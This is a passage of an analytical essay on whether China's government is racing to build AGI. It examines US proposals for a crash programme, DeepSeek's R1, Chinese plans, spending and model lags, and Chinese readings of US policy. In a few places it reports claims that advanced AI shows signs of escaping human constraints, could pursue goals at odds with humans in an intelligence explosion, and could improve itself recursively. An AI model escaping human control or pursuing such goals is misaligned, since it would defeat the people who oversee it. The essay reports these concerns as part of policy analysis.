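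Lovely also found technical mistakes. The commission referred to a product called "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and described OpenAI as a model when it is a company. Its definition of AGI was inconsistent, because it covered systems as good as people but also required them to outdo the best human minds at every task. These mistakes suggest that nobody with much technical knowledge had checked the part of the report that proposed a wartime-scale effort, though they do not show that the commission was wrong about China.

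Lovely did not claim that China was definitely not building AGI. He objected to the burden of proof, and the commissioners disagreed with him on that point. Michael Kuiken, who had proposed the idea, said to Axios in early 2025 that he had told his colleagues the United States should always expect China to be more advanced than it had believed, and should not wait for its intelligence agencies to report that they had underestimated China's progress. His colleague Randall Schriver said he worried more about Americans being complacent while China surged ahead than about regulation being too light.

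Kuiken went further that May. He assumed that China's best work was "behind the curtain", as The Washington Times (2025) reports, and estimated that the American project would cost $10 billion to $30 billion over several years. He dismissed the worry about starting an arms race because he thought one was already under way.

This makes some sense. Intelligence agencies were badly wrong about the first Soviet atomic bomb, and if surprise is much worse than wasted money, a government should prepare even without firm evidence. The sum is also small next to private spending. Chan, a China specialist at Brookings who testified to a House committee in April 2026, cites a forecast that large technology companies would invest about $650 billion in AI that year.

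But an assumption that holds "at all times" does not respond to evidence. If American spies reported that China had no AGI project, Congress would have to suppose, under Kuiken's rule, that the real project was hidden. Compton reasoned similarly about the German bomb in 1942, but he had the excuse of a war, and the Americans later sent a mission to check. Kuiken's rule also covers only how advanced China is, not what it is trying to build. Someone could accept the rule in full, conclude that Washington should watch more closely, protect its models and prepare, and still reject a public race.

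### Whether technology companies created the belief

Ó hÉigeartaigh had earlier concluded, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, that "US-associated actors" had constructed and promoted the story of a race to superintelligence almost alone. He and three co-authors then wrote *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), which examines the industry's role and is a source for Transformer's article. Their study traces who used the story, when, and for what purpose. It compares technology companies' statements in advertisements, white papers, lobbying documents and congressional hearings with the policies the companies wanted and the contracts they won.

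In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, went jogging in Tiananmen Square while trying to win favour with the Chinese government. In 2018, when senators questioned him about a privacy scandal, he warned that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Military suppliers also cited Chinese competition to argue for more defence spending. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI, and his company received a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

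OpenAI's 2025 submission to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan is probably the most telling example. It mentions China more than 30 times and in support of every proposal, including one to relax copyright limits on training data. Because OpenAI gives the same reason for everything it wants, it is probably choosing that reason for its effect. The AI Now Institute, a research group that criticizes the industry, calls the arms-race story a critical asset for American AI firms because it wins them government backing.

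There is good evidence that companies used the story and gained from it, but it is harder to establish that officials got it from them. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) comes closest. It analyses Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024 and finds that industry witnesses connected American values with lightly regulated AI, and that several senators then made the same connection. But politicians also had their own motives. At a May 2025 hearing cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both talked about beating China. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) attributes the story largely to state actors and policy pundits, who saw that the same AI could serve civilian and military purposes.

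The chip controls also count against the idea that industry invented the threat. Nvidia lost a great deal of business because of them and has argued against them, while Anthropic has lobbied for tighter ones. The two companies have opposite interests, but both used the story of a Chinese threat to support their positions. Several of the people who designed the controls had worked at a research centre funded mainly by Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes. The foundation also had ties to AI companies, including a $30 million grant to OpenAI, and it is the main funder of Transformer, as the article discloses.

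The co-authors accept that some advocates of the race story are sincere, and several had good grounds for concern. Beijing had said publicly that it wanted to lead the world in AI and to use it in its armed forces. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* reports the arguments of two men who were not speaking for AI companies. Dmitri Alperovitch, a security analyst, told Congress in 2026 that AI would transform every battlefield and industry. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, took China's efforts to obtain American chips as a sign of how much it valued them.

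These are grounds for treating China as a serious competitor in AI, but they do not show that it was trying to build AGI first, and most of the people who gave them did not need to show that. The overestimate seems to have come later, when a well-founded worry about Chinese AI became a claim that China was racing to AGI. Companies had reason to encourage that claim because it made their own main product the answer. Aschenbrenner and some of Biden's officials made it more because of their forecasts of the technology than because of anything China had done.

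### DeepSeek's R1 and what Americans had expected

On 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration, DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. It performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming, and anyone could download it. OpenAI had shown the first version of o1 only four months earlier.

Many Americans had expected a much longer delay. In May 2024 Schmidt, the former chair of the 2021 commission, said the United States was perhaps two or three years ahead. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* blames this complacency on the beliefs that China could not make breakthroughs without the best chips and that its companies could copy but not invent. Both beliefs went against the evidence available at the time, although the essay adds that commentators then overstated what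 DeepSeek had achieved.

Evidence of DeepSeek's progress was public. In May 2024 the company had released a model so cheap to use that it started a price war in China. On 20 November, the day after the commission called for a Manhattan Project, DeepSeek released a preview of R1 that came close to OpenAI's early version of o1 on some mathematics tests. On 26 December it released V3, the model R1 was built on, with a detailed technical paper. Anyone who followed Chinese AI in late 2024 could have tried the preview, whereas analysts before Pearl Harbor had to pick out a few signals from a mass of secret messages.

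#### The $5.6 million figure

Much of the excitement was about cost. DeepSeek had written that training V3 took 2.788 million hours of chip time, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Commentators compared that figure with the billions American companies were spending, but the two numbers measured different things.

| Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $5.6 million | Chip time for the final training of V3 |
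| $294,000 | Chip time for the further training that turned V3 into R1, which DeepSeek published in September 2025 |
| About $1.6 billion | All of DeepSeek's servers, as estimated by the chip analysts SemiAnalysis |

DeepSeek said in its own paper that the $5.6 million excluded earlier research and failed experiments. The figure also excluded salaries and the price of buying the chips. SemiAnalysis estimated DeepSeek's stock of chips from outside the company, so its figure is uncertain, but even a much lower one would make DeepSeek a well-funded company. DeepSeek probably reported the $5.6 million honestly, but the figure is very misleading if read as the price of catching up with OpenAI.

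#### Whether known trends predicted R1

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued within days that V3's cost was about what people should have expected. By his estimate, the cost of training a model of a given ability was falling about fourfold each year. V3 appeared roughly a year after American companies had trained comparable models, and he judged it about a factor of two weaker, so a cost eight times lower would have been on trend. Anthropic had spent tens of millions of dollars on its own model of that generation. If that model had cost $40 million, for example, a V3 that was on trend would have cost $5 million.

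Amodei thought R1's closeness to o1 was also unsurprising, because the training method behind both was new. A little extra spending on a new method brings large gains, so several companies could reach a similar level for a while before those with more chips pulled ahead again.

Amodei was not neutral, since his company competes with DeepSeek and his essay argued for stronger export controls. His calculation was also easier to make in hindsight, because he had to choose a figure for how much weaker V3 was. But his main assumption, that costs were falling, predated the essay, and the November preview had given direct warning of R1. The trend did not show which company would reach the lower cost first, so the surprise was mostly that a Chinese company did, which Amodei agreed was significant.

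#### The market fall

Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value on 27 January 2025, a one-day record for any company. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, attribute this to fears that efficient models would reduce demand for its chips. So investors were mainly changing their minds about how many chips AI needs, and only indirectly about China.

The timing of the fall is also odd, because R1 had been out for a week and the $5.6 million figure for a month. Investors seem to have reacted when DeepSeek's app became popular and widely discussed. The fall is therefore a poor measure of how much new information R1 contained, although it shows how few people had been paying attention.

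### The policies that followed

Within days Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, told colleagues that people were calling R1 a "Sputnik moment" for AI, and described it as a wake-up call. Officials and politicians then drew different lessons from it.

One lesson drawn from DeepSeek's R1 was that the United States should regulate AI less. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said R1 proved that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI. But Trump had revoked the order on the same day that DeepSeek released R1, so Sacks was using the surprise to defend a decision that the model can't have caused.

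Another view was that the United States should tighten its export controls. Schriver told Axios that the timing of DeepSeek's disclosure was "really quite helpful", since the new administration was considering tighter controls. A House committee accused Nvidia of designing chips to get round the existing rules and asked whether restricted chips were reaching China through Singapore. In April 2025 the administration began to require licences for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and Nvidia took a charge of several billion dollars on chips it could no longer sell there.

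R1 was an ambiguous test of the controls. DeepSeek had trained it on H800s, a slower version of Nvidia's best chip that was legal to export under the October 2022 rules until Washington tightened them a year later. Critics concluded that the controls had failed. Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund drew the opposite conclusion in a debate reported by IT Brief New Zealand, citing the complaint by DeepSeek's founder that the company's problem was bans on advanced chips, not money. Liu and Widder notice that the argument for controls can reinforce itself. The controls lead to weaker chips, a Chinese company does well with them, and officials use its success to justify more controls. If DeepSeek had done badly, officials could have said that the controls were working and should stay.

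It is hard to say how much of this was due to R1, because Sacks, Schriver and the House committee already wanted these policies. R1 gave each of them a better argument and a larger audience, much as the Soviet bomb did for Edward Teller in 1949. But R1 did not produce a crash programme, and Kuiken was still seeking support for the AGI project four months later.

R1 was also a mild case of underestimation. The American companies kept their lead in computing power, and OpenAI released a cheaper reasoning model of its own within two weeks. The episode shows that Americans could misjudge a rival's progress even when the rival was publishing it, but it is not evidence of what would follow if a Chinese laboratory made a larger advance and kept it secret.

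### What R1 revealed about China's ambitions

In January 2025, Americans were surprised to learn that a Chinese company could come within months of the best American models with worse chips. Many also concluded from this capability that China was racing for AGI, though a good model does not prove that ambition.

R1 was weak evidence that Beijing was racing for AGI. DeepSeek, which built it, was a private company that had grown out of a hedge fund, and the fund had paid for its research. A state project would presumably have given its best team more chips. To use invented numbers, suppose an analyst had put the chance that Beijing was racing at 25 per cent before R1. A model like R1 had a 60 per cent chance of appearing by early 2025 if Beijing was racing, and 50 per cent if it was not, because private companies would be trying either way. The analyst should then raise the estimate only to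 about 29 per cent (0.15 ÷ 0.525). The update stays small unless R1 was much more likely to come from a country whose government was racing.

Before DeepSeek released R1, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told Chinese interviewers that the company's goal was AGI. Few people in Washington took much notice while the company seemed unimportant. After the release, some people there overcorrected and treated his goal as China's national goal.

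R1 provided little evidence of the Chinese government's earlier intentions, but it gave the government a reason to form new ones and may have changed its aims. On the day R1 was released, Liang attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang, and in February 2025 he was among the business leaders Xi Jinping invited to a televised symposium.

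## 2025 and 2026: the evidence on whether China is trying to build AGI

By the end of February 2025 Liang Wenfeng had met both China's premier and its president, and analysts wanted to know whether the state shared his goal of building AGI or only supported his company. They have since given three main answers, mostly citing the same plans, budgets and speeches, so they disagree largely about what each kind of evidence can show.

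### Three readings

On the first reading, China is not racing, and its leaders care most about diffusion, the spread of AI into use across the economy. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argued in The Wire China in September 2025 that most of Beijing's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent. These advisers saw current methods as a promising step towards it, but probably not enough. The leadership had not made AGI a national target, and nobody had found signs of a Manhattan Project-style investment. It wanted an economy that no longer depended on cheap exports. Chan similarly told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers were aiming for a general-purpose technology for factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices, rather than AGI.

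In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, Johnson (2025), of the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, gives the second reading, which is that AGI has moved from a distant hope in 2017 to an explicit goal of the Communist Party's planners. On Johnson's account, the Party pursues both AGI and the diffusion of AI through the economy, because useful products bring in money and public support while breakthroughs free China from foreign technology. Evidence that Beijing wants AI in every factory is therefore consistent with this reading. Johnson and Chan disagree about whether the state is steering its most advanced research towards AGI.

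The third reading is that China has a mixture of aims, and that no single one explains what it is doing. Jacob Stokes's CNAS report of August 2026 considers four interpretations of China's behaviour and concludes that the best account combines all of them. ChinaTalk had come to a similar view in 2025, in a staged debate that ended with criticism of the question being debated. The objection was that "China" was not trying to do any one thing, because founders dreamed of AGI, officials wanted practical results and investors wavered.

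### What the state has planned

In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI+" policy. According to a summary in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, the policy's targets are for AI devices, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) and applications to reach 70 per cent of the economy by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. These targets measure how widely AI is used, so officials could meet them with the models they already have. A ministry would make more progress towards them by giving all its staff a mediocre assistant than by funding a major discovery.

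Johnson reads the policy differently, as having "effectively" made applied AGI a benchmark of national modernisation. That reading depends on the word "effectively", because none of the phrases Johnson quotes from the policy contains the Chinese term for AGI. They refer to intelligent agents, scientific models and "AI-native" companies. Johnson also cites a June 2025 meeting at the industry ministry where officials called for "general large models and industry-specific large models", but "general" there seems to mean only that a model is not built for one industry. Johnson is also inconsistent about the early years, quoting the term for AGI from the 2017 plan and then writing that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of using it.

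The local evidence is better. In 2020 the Beijing city government and the science ministry backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence to build agents with the core mental abilities of people. In May 2023 the city published measures for "exploring new paths toward AGI", including shared computing power, open training data and research on brain-inspired systems. Anhui province had a three-year AGI plan and held a competition that drew more than 300 teams. Shanghai began its own programme in April 2025. These documents have AGI in their titles, so their interest in it does not have to be inferred.

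It is unclear how much the titles mean. ChinaTalk's sceptic points out that the local plans mostly describe health care, city management and self-driving cars. The industry ministry also named AGI, alongside the metaverse, as a focus of one funding round. The projects in that round were to build data centres with 1,024 chips by 2025, while the largest American clusters had about a hundred times as many. Local officials in any country learn to use favoured terms in grant applications, and some of China's AGI programmes are probably ordinary AI programmes relabelled. That explanation fits the Beijing institute less well, because its founders chose AGI as their goal about two years before ChatGPT made it fashionable.

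The 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs from 2026 to 2030, continues the emphasis on applying AI. A passage quoted by Yang Jianlei in the Party journal *Red Flag Manuscript* calls for deepening AI+ and drawing on China's data, complete range of industries and many places to apply the technology. Yang describes AI as a new tool of production, not a mind independent of people, and hopes China can escape what the essay calls the West's brute-force approach of piling up chips and electricity. The essay is one scholar's view, which the journal offered for readers to consider, so it isn't binding. But it would be odd for a Party journal to print it if the Party were preparing its officials for an AGI crash programme.

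Chan also finds that the plan gives priority to "embodied AI", meaning robots, self-driving cars and other machines that act in the physical world. He counts this as diffusion. But according to American Affairs, many Chinese supporters of embodied AI doubt that bigger language models will ever lead to AGI, and think that machines that learn from the physical world might. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who study Chinese science at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly saw the citywide use of embodied AI in Wuhan as an alternative route to AGI in a 2025 report. China's work on embodied AI can therefore be evidence of either diffusion or an attempt to build AGI.

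This is a fair warning against expecting a Chinese AGI project to look like an American one. It also makes the second reading hard to test. If language models, robots and brain research all count as AGI work, almost any serious AI policy would be evidence for that reading.

Xi Jinping's statements are also open to interpretation. In April 2025 he told the Politburo to seize the initiative in AI and win the advantage, which Johnson takes as tacit approval of AGI as an attainable goal. In July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, he called AI an engine of growth and said it should be a trusted tool of humanity, according to the state news agency Xinhua. As reported, neither speech included a goal of building AI that matches or surpasses people. American intelligence agencies have also spoken only in general terms in public. In their annual threat assessment of March 2025, they judged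 that China almost certainly had a national strategy to replace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030, a judgment compatible with the views of Chan, Johnson and Stokes.

### The word for AGI

Much of the second reading depends on how to translate 通用人工智能. Hannas and Chang told Mercy Kuo of The Diplomat that the term's ambiguity is a myth. The computer scientist Pei Wang proposed the Chinese term for the same idea his colleague Ben Goertzel was popularizing in English as AGI. Hannas and Chang's team has studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and found that writers use the two terms interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese.

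ChinaTalk's sceptic offers a counterexample from People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper. A couple of months after the Politburo used the term in 2023, the newspaper published an article explaining it. The article contrasted AI that does one job with AI that does many, and said the second kind was still at an early stage. Chinese officials learn partly from such articles what a new phrase from the leadership requires of them, so the article is good evidence of what they understood.

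Both sides may be right about different documents. A term can have a settled meaning among researchers and a vaguer one in a Politburo statement, just as an American politician who promises "AI leadership" may have no particular system in mind. The official meaning may also be changing. In January 2026 People's Daily published a conversation with Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, about why the world was paying attention to superintelligence. The newspaper's commentator treated superintelligence as separate from 通用人工智能 and said people were enthusiastically discussing the latter. That distinction makes more sense if readers already take 通用人工智能 to mean something close to AGI.

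Even so, a correct translation is weaker evidence that China is trying to build AGI than Hannas and Chang suggest when they conclude that both countries are talking about "the same endgame". A ministry can mean exactly what OpenAI means by AGI, but list it in a funding round next to the metaverse and give it very little money.

### Money and chips

Spending is harder to fake than a slogan. ChinaTalk and Chan give these figures:

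| Investor | Commitment | Roughly per year |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | $53 billion over three years | $18 billion |
| Bank of China | $140 billion over five years | $28 billion |
| Microsoft | Spending in 2025 | $80 billion |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | Plans for 2026 | $650 billion |

The Bank of China's money is meant for the whole AI industry, including robotics, new materials and biological manufacturing. Even if all of it went to frontier models, it would equal about 4 per cent of what the four American companies planned to spend in 2026.

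But China's low spending could mean either that it doesn't want AGI or that it can't buy the chips. ChinaTalk's believer says that Chinese companies would build enormous clusters if export controls let them buy the chips. The sceptic replies that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but spread them over many small data centres that often stand idle. A government in a hurry to build AGI could have put those chips in a few large clusters instead.

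When Washington relaxed its controls and allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China, the Chinese government limited imports to protect its own chip industry, according to Brookings. A government that believed AGI was a few years away and that the winner would dominate would surely have taken every chip on offer. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an analyst put the chance that Beijing was racing at 25 per cent, and thought that a racing government would limit these imports one time in ten and any other government half the time. News of the limits should then lower the estimate to about 6 per cent (0.025 ÷ 0.4). With any plausible numbers, the H200 decision is much stronger evidence than DeepSeek's R1 was.

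This evidence bears only on a race in the near term. A government that expected to need AGI in fifteen years, and did not trust the Americans to keep selling it chips, might also accept a slower start while it built its own supply. Chan describes China's effort to make its own chips as "Manhattan Project-like". Chinese companies supplied 41 per cent of the country's AI chips in 2025, whereas before 2023 Nvidia alone supplied at least 90 per cent. Huawei expects to make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, and a rival, Cambricon, plans to deliver 500,000. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the most advanced kind of chipmaking machine, though commercial use is probably years away.

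The chip programme is evidence both for and against the first reading. It shows that the Chinese state can still concentrate money and people on a technology it thinks essential, so the lack of a similar AGI programme is probably a choice. But a long-term AGI programme would also need an independent supply of chips first. Johnson and Chan can therefore both cite the chip programme, and only how Beijing later uses the chips will show who was right.

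### What the companies want

There is much less doubt that several Chinese companies are trying to build AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was a certainty and that superintelligence was the final goal. He described three stages, in which AI first learns from people, then acts on their behalf, and finally improves itself and surpasses them. His reasons are commercial. ChinaTalk quotes him as saying that wages make up half of the world's output, so a system able to do most human work would create the world's largest industry. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, has called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. In June 2026 DeepSeek was planning to at least double the size of every department to become a "driving force" in AGI, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US*.

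Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu, has gone furthest. In July 2026 its co-founder, Tang Jie, told employees that they would spend the next two years working on AI systems that can improve themselves, in an effort called the "Touch High Project", according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by Mint. In this process, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, an AI system helps to build a better one, which then helps to build the next. Tang has also called it a critical path to AGI (Li, 2026, *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*). He also promised to invest billions of dollars in "extreme safety governance", including research into how AI systems reach their decisions.

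Other Chinese developers are pursuing self-improving AI. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) presents this as an attempt to close the gap with Anthropic. In *Trump on superintelligence*, the blogger jacquesthibs (2026) notes that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improving AI "a very plain idea". The blogger's impression is that Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. This may explain why some of their engineers work towards self-improving systems but tell the Journal that an existential threat seems remote.

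Tang's statement is more convincing than a slogan because he was speaking to his own staff and setting two years of their work, although Zhipu also had a stock listing to promote. Not every Chinese chief executive talks this way. Robin Li of Baidu has argued that the best AI is far from AGI and that nobody knows how to get there. When Chan wrote for Brookings in early 2026 that Chinese companies seldom discussed AGI, he named Liang and Wu as exceptions. By the autumn there were so many exceptions that his description no longer fitted the leading companies, although it may still fit the government.

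State-led funds invested in Zhipu in March 2025, so the Chinese state owns part of a company that is openly trying to build self-improving AI. The investments were small by American standards and do not prove that any government official shares Tang's plans.

### How far behind Chinese models are

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single scale and measures how much earlier an American model reached each leading Chinese model's score. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. In April, Chan estimated the lag at "several months or more".

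American models had seemed to be pulling away until Z.ai's GLM 5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 appeared over the summer, a staff writer says in ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*. A September essay by Zhou Li reports that Artificial Analysis, a testing company that combines several tests into one score, ranked Kimi K3 fourth out of 189 models. That rank doesn't show how many months Kimi K3 is behind the leading models, and it can change with the next release.

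A third method is to time how long a Chinese company takes to match a particular American advance. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that the American think tank IAPS expected a Chinese equivalent by February 2027, about ten months after the announcement. Z.ai said in August, after only four months, that it had matched the technology. Zhou reports that its GLM-5.3 model beat a later version of Mythos on one test of reasoning about such flaws. A company can match a rival on one skill before it catches up overall, and in September Chinese researchers were still telling the Journal that they trailed American laboratories by months or more.

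So the best estimate is a lag of several months, shorter for some skills, but it doesn't cover either country's unreleased models.

A small gap is weak evidence of ambition because following takes far fewer resources than leading. Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, said at a Beijing conference in January 2026 that once somebody has shown a method works, Chinese teams can usually reproduce it within months and often make it more efficient, but they are less willing to spend years on a problem that may have no solution. ChinaTalk translated the discussion in *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*. Some Chinese companies have also used distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of American ones, although Chan thinks this accounts for only part of their progress.

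A country could stay six months behind for a decade in this way without ever trying to be first, and on Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's definition it would not be racing to AGI. A growing gap would not show that China had lost interest either, since it might only mean that the shortage of chips had begun to slow its progress. At the same conference, Lin Junyang, then technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, estimated that the US had ten to a hundred times as much computing power as China.

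### The Qiushi essay

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal, published an essay on AI governance under the name Qing Yuan. One sentence, which drew attention abroad, warns that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion", and that it could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to jacquesthibs.

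The sentence is less dramatic in context. It follows passages on faked recordings of politicians, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. The essay recommends better safety testing, firm limits, room for companies to experiment, and international cooperation that begins with uncontroversial subjects such as disaster relief, but it does not propose slowing down. Some Chinese readers also take "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) more loosely to mean a burst of progress. The essay appeared three days before Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen, so the editors may have had foreign readers in mind.

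China's internet regulator had already given a similar warning in 2025, saying that AI might make a sudden leap in intelligence, copy itself and compete with people for control. Eleven days after the *Qiushi* essay came out, the journal's website republished the essay's section on risks with that remark unchanged. But officials do not all emphasise the same dangers. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote an essay on AI in September that did not mention human extinction, as Thorbecke notes in *AI Armageddon looks different from China*. His first concern was that people would use AI to destabilise society.

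One argument that China is not racing to build AGI is that its leaders do not take the more extreme possibilities seriously. The essay in *Qiushi* weakens that argument, because a journal that represents the Party's views has now presented an intelligence explosion as a real prospect. But one sentence in *Qiushi* cannot show how Beijing would act on that belief, since someone who expects an intelligence explosion might try to get there first or try to prevent it. Many people at American AI laboratories fear the technology and build it anyway.

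### Does it matter what Beijing intends?

Some people would say this question is irrelevant, because Chinese companies might reach AGI without any decision by the state, and a government that is uninterested today might change its mind next month.

The response to Mythos gives the second part of this objection some support. When Anthropic released the model, the Journal reports, Beijing reacted with alarm and pressed Chinese companies to match it. China had a claimed equivalent in about four months, without needing a new five-year plan. If AGI arrived in a form as obviously useful to spies and soldiers, Chinese officials would probably not stay indifferent for long.

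The first part is weaker, because the state controls much of what a company would need. It decides which foreign chips may enter the country and influences who gets Huawei's. It has also been willing to make companies wait. In 2023, Sheehan recalls, they held back new models for three to six months while regulators worked out a licensing system. A company could still reach AGI with a very efficient method that needed few chips, but it would have to find that method before American rivals with far more computing power, and then keep the authorities from taking an interest in the result.

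If China's government changed its mind and decided to pursue AGI, it could not expand its computing power immediately, because new chip factories take years to build. The quickest step would be to gather existing chips. Huawei and Cambricon together plan to make about 1.25 million in 2026, so a determined government might assemble a very large cluster within months, which would give rivals a little warning.

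The objection is strongest for policies that make sense whatever Xi intends, such as protecting models from theft or tracking how many chips China makes. The case for a public American crash programme, however, depends on his intentions. If Chinese leaders are undecided, as Stokes's mixture suggests, their aims will depend partly on what Washington does. Since they can change their minds quickly, Washington has reason to be cautious about the actions most likely to change them.

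### What would tell the readings apart

Most of the evidence so far fits more than one reading. New plans that praise AI, another good model or another founder's speech would not help much. ChinaTalk suggested in 2025 that the sign of a real change would be a radical concentration of resources together with a new tone in public statements. Several other developments would also be informative:

| If this happened | It would favour |
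|---|---|
| Ministries moved scattered chips into one or two giant clusters for a frontier laboratory | AGI as a central state goal |
| A national plan set targets for what models can do, as well as for how many people use them | AGI as a central state goal |
| Beijing gave factories and hospitals first claim on scarce chips | Diffusion |
| Laboratories grew bolder on private money while state plans stayed about use | A mixture |

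Johnson predicted in 2025 that more prescriptive targets for computing power and model capability would follow, so the second row tests the second reading against one of its own predictions.

If China kept its best AI models secret, that would not prove it was trying to build AGI. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* imagines a future in which China's strongest model stays inside laboratories and ministries, and outsiders hear only rumours of it. An American agency might take such secrecy as proof of a race. Reuters reported in July 2026 that Chinese regulators were already considering limits on foreign access to the country's best models. A government could impose such limits simply to stop people from using the models to break into computers, and Washington had restricted its own companies' models that year for much the same reason.

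Z.ai's project may be the most useful test, because it will run until mid-2028 and its purpose is clear. If the state gives Tang chips that it refuses to other companies, Johnson's reading will look much more plausible. If it lets him raise his own money and continue, that would fit Stokes's reading. If regulators push his researchers towards industrial products or stop the work on self-improvement, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Chan will have been right about the government, even though some Chinese companies were racing.

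A secret state programme might show none of this. But it would still need researchers, and China's best AI researchers publish a great deal, so one possible sign of such a programme is that a group of them stops publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov concluded that the Americans were working on an atomic bomb after he noticed that their papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from the journals.

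## 2022 to 2026: how Beijing reads American AI ambitions

In 1942 Flyorov correctly inferred that the Americans were working on an atomic bomb because they had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. Chinese analysts now have the opposite problem, because Americans talk about beating China at AI all the time and disagree about what that means. The analysts have to decide which of these people speak for the United States, and they can overestimate or underestimate American ambitions, just as Washington can misjudge China's.

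### Official lines and individual views

Chinese statements vary widely in authority. A speech by Xi Jinping sets policy, and a ministry spokesperson gives the government's position. State newspapers often take stronger positions than the ministries. Professors speak for themselves, although most of the best known work at state universities and know the limits on what they can say.

Beijing's official line has hardened. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance attacked authoritarian governments' use of AI in a speech in Paris. According to Global Times, the foreign ministry's Guo Jiakun replied that China was working hard on AI, took its safety seriously and favoured open-source technology. In April 2026, when Washington made accusations about AI laboratories' intellectual property, Guo called them groundless and told the United States to stop its "technological coercion", according to China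 Daily's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026). In July, Xi told the World AI Conference that humans must always control AI and urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", which Mint describes as a veiled jab at American chip controls.

These statements blame the United States for turning AI into a contest and present China as a willing partner. They are also meant to win support abroad. *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) describes the July speech as an appeal for global cooperation. The statements are therefore poor evidence of what Chinese leaders privately believe. Officials could have written them whether they thought the United States was about to build superintelligence or thought superintelligence was hype.

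Cai Cuihong, who studies the United States at Fudan University in Shanghai, describes three stages of American policy in Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026). The first Trump administration focused on which Chinese companies might obtain American technology. The Biden administration identified what limits a country's AI capability and restricted each item, from chip design software to high-bandwidth memory. Its officials called this a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies, but Cai notes that the range of restricted technologies kept growing. The second Trump administration also wants other countries to adopt American chips, models and standards.

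Cai says the Biden controls explicitly targeted China's ability to build frontier AI, though the administration gave a different main reason in public. Cai may have inferred this aim from what the controls restricted, which was reasonable, since several of their designers had AGI in mind. Cai also sees that Americans disagree about how to compete with China, though on Cai's account they agree that they must. Nvidia wants chips sold to China, Anthropic does not, and the Commerce Department has to weigh security against lost markets.

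Lu Chuanying of Tongji University attributes a more unified plan to Washington. In an essay in the Tsinghua University collection *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Lu describes an American "model-centric" path with AGI as its ultimate goal, and dates the government's groundwork for AGI to a 2016 Obama administration report. But that report said general AI was at least decades away and that worries about it should have little effect on current policy. Lu also calls Stargate, a huge data-centre venture, the cornerstone of a January 2025 executive order, but President Biden signed that order a week before OpenAI and its private partners announced Stargate.

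Lu's mistakes closely resemble American ones. Some Americans mistakenly thought China's 2017 plan contained an AGI programme, and others mistook Liang Wenfeng's ambition for Beijing's. Lu also writes that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI, which Hannas and Chang would dispute.

Lu's account of American policy omits the 2024 proposal for an AGI Manhattan Project, perhaps because it came from an advisory commission. But Lu cites the Genesis Mission, a November 2025 order to use frontier models in government research on energy, materials and other sciences. The order compares the effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. A Chinese analyst looking for an American AGI programme could quote that comparison, although the rest of the order is mostly about applications. Americans reading China's AI+ policy can likewise focus on passages that suggest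 an AGI programme or on the applications that make up most of the policy.

### Mythos

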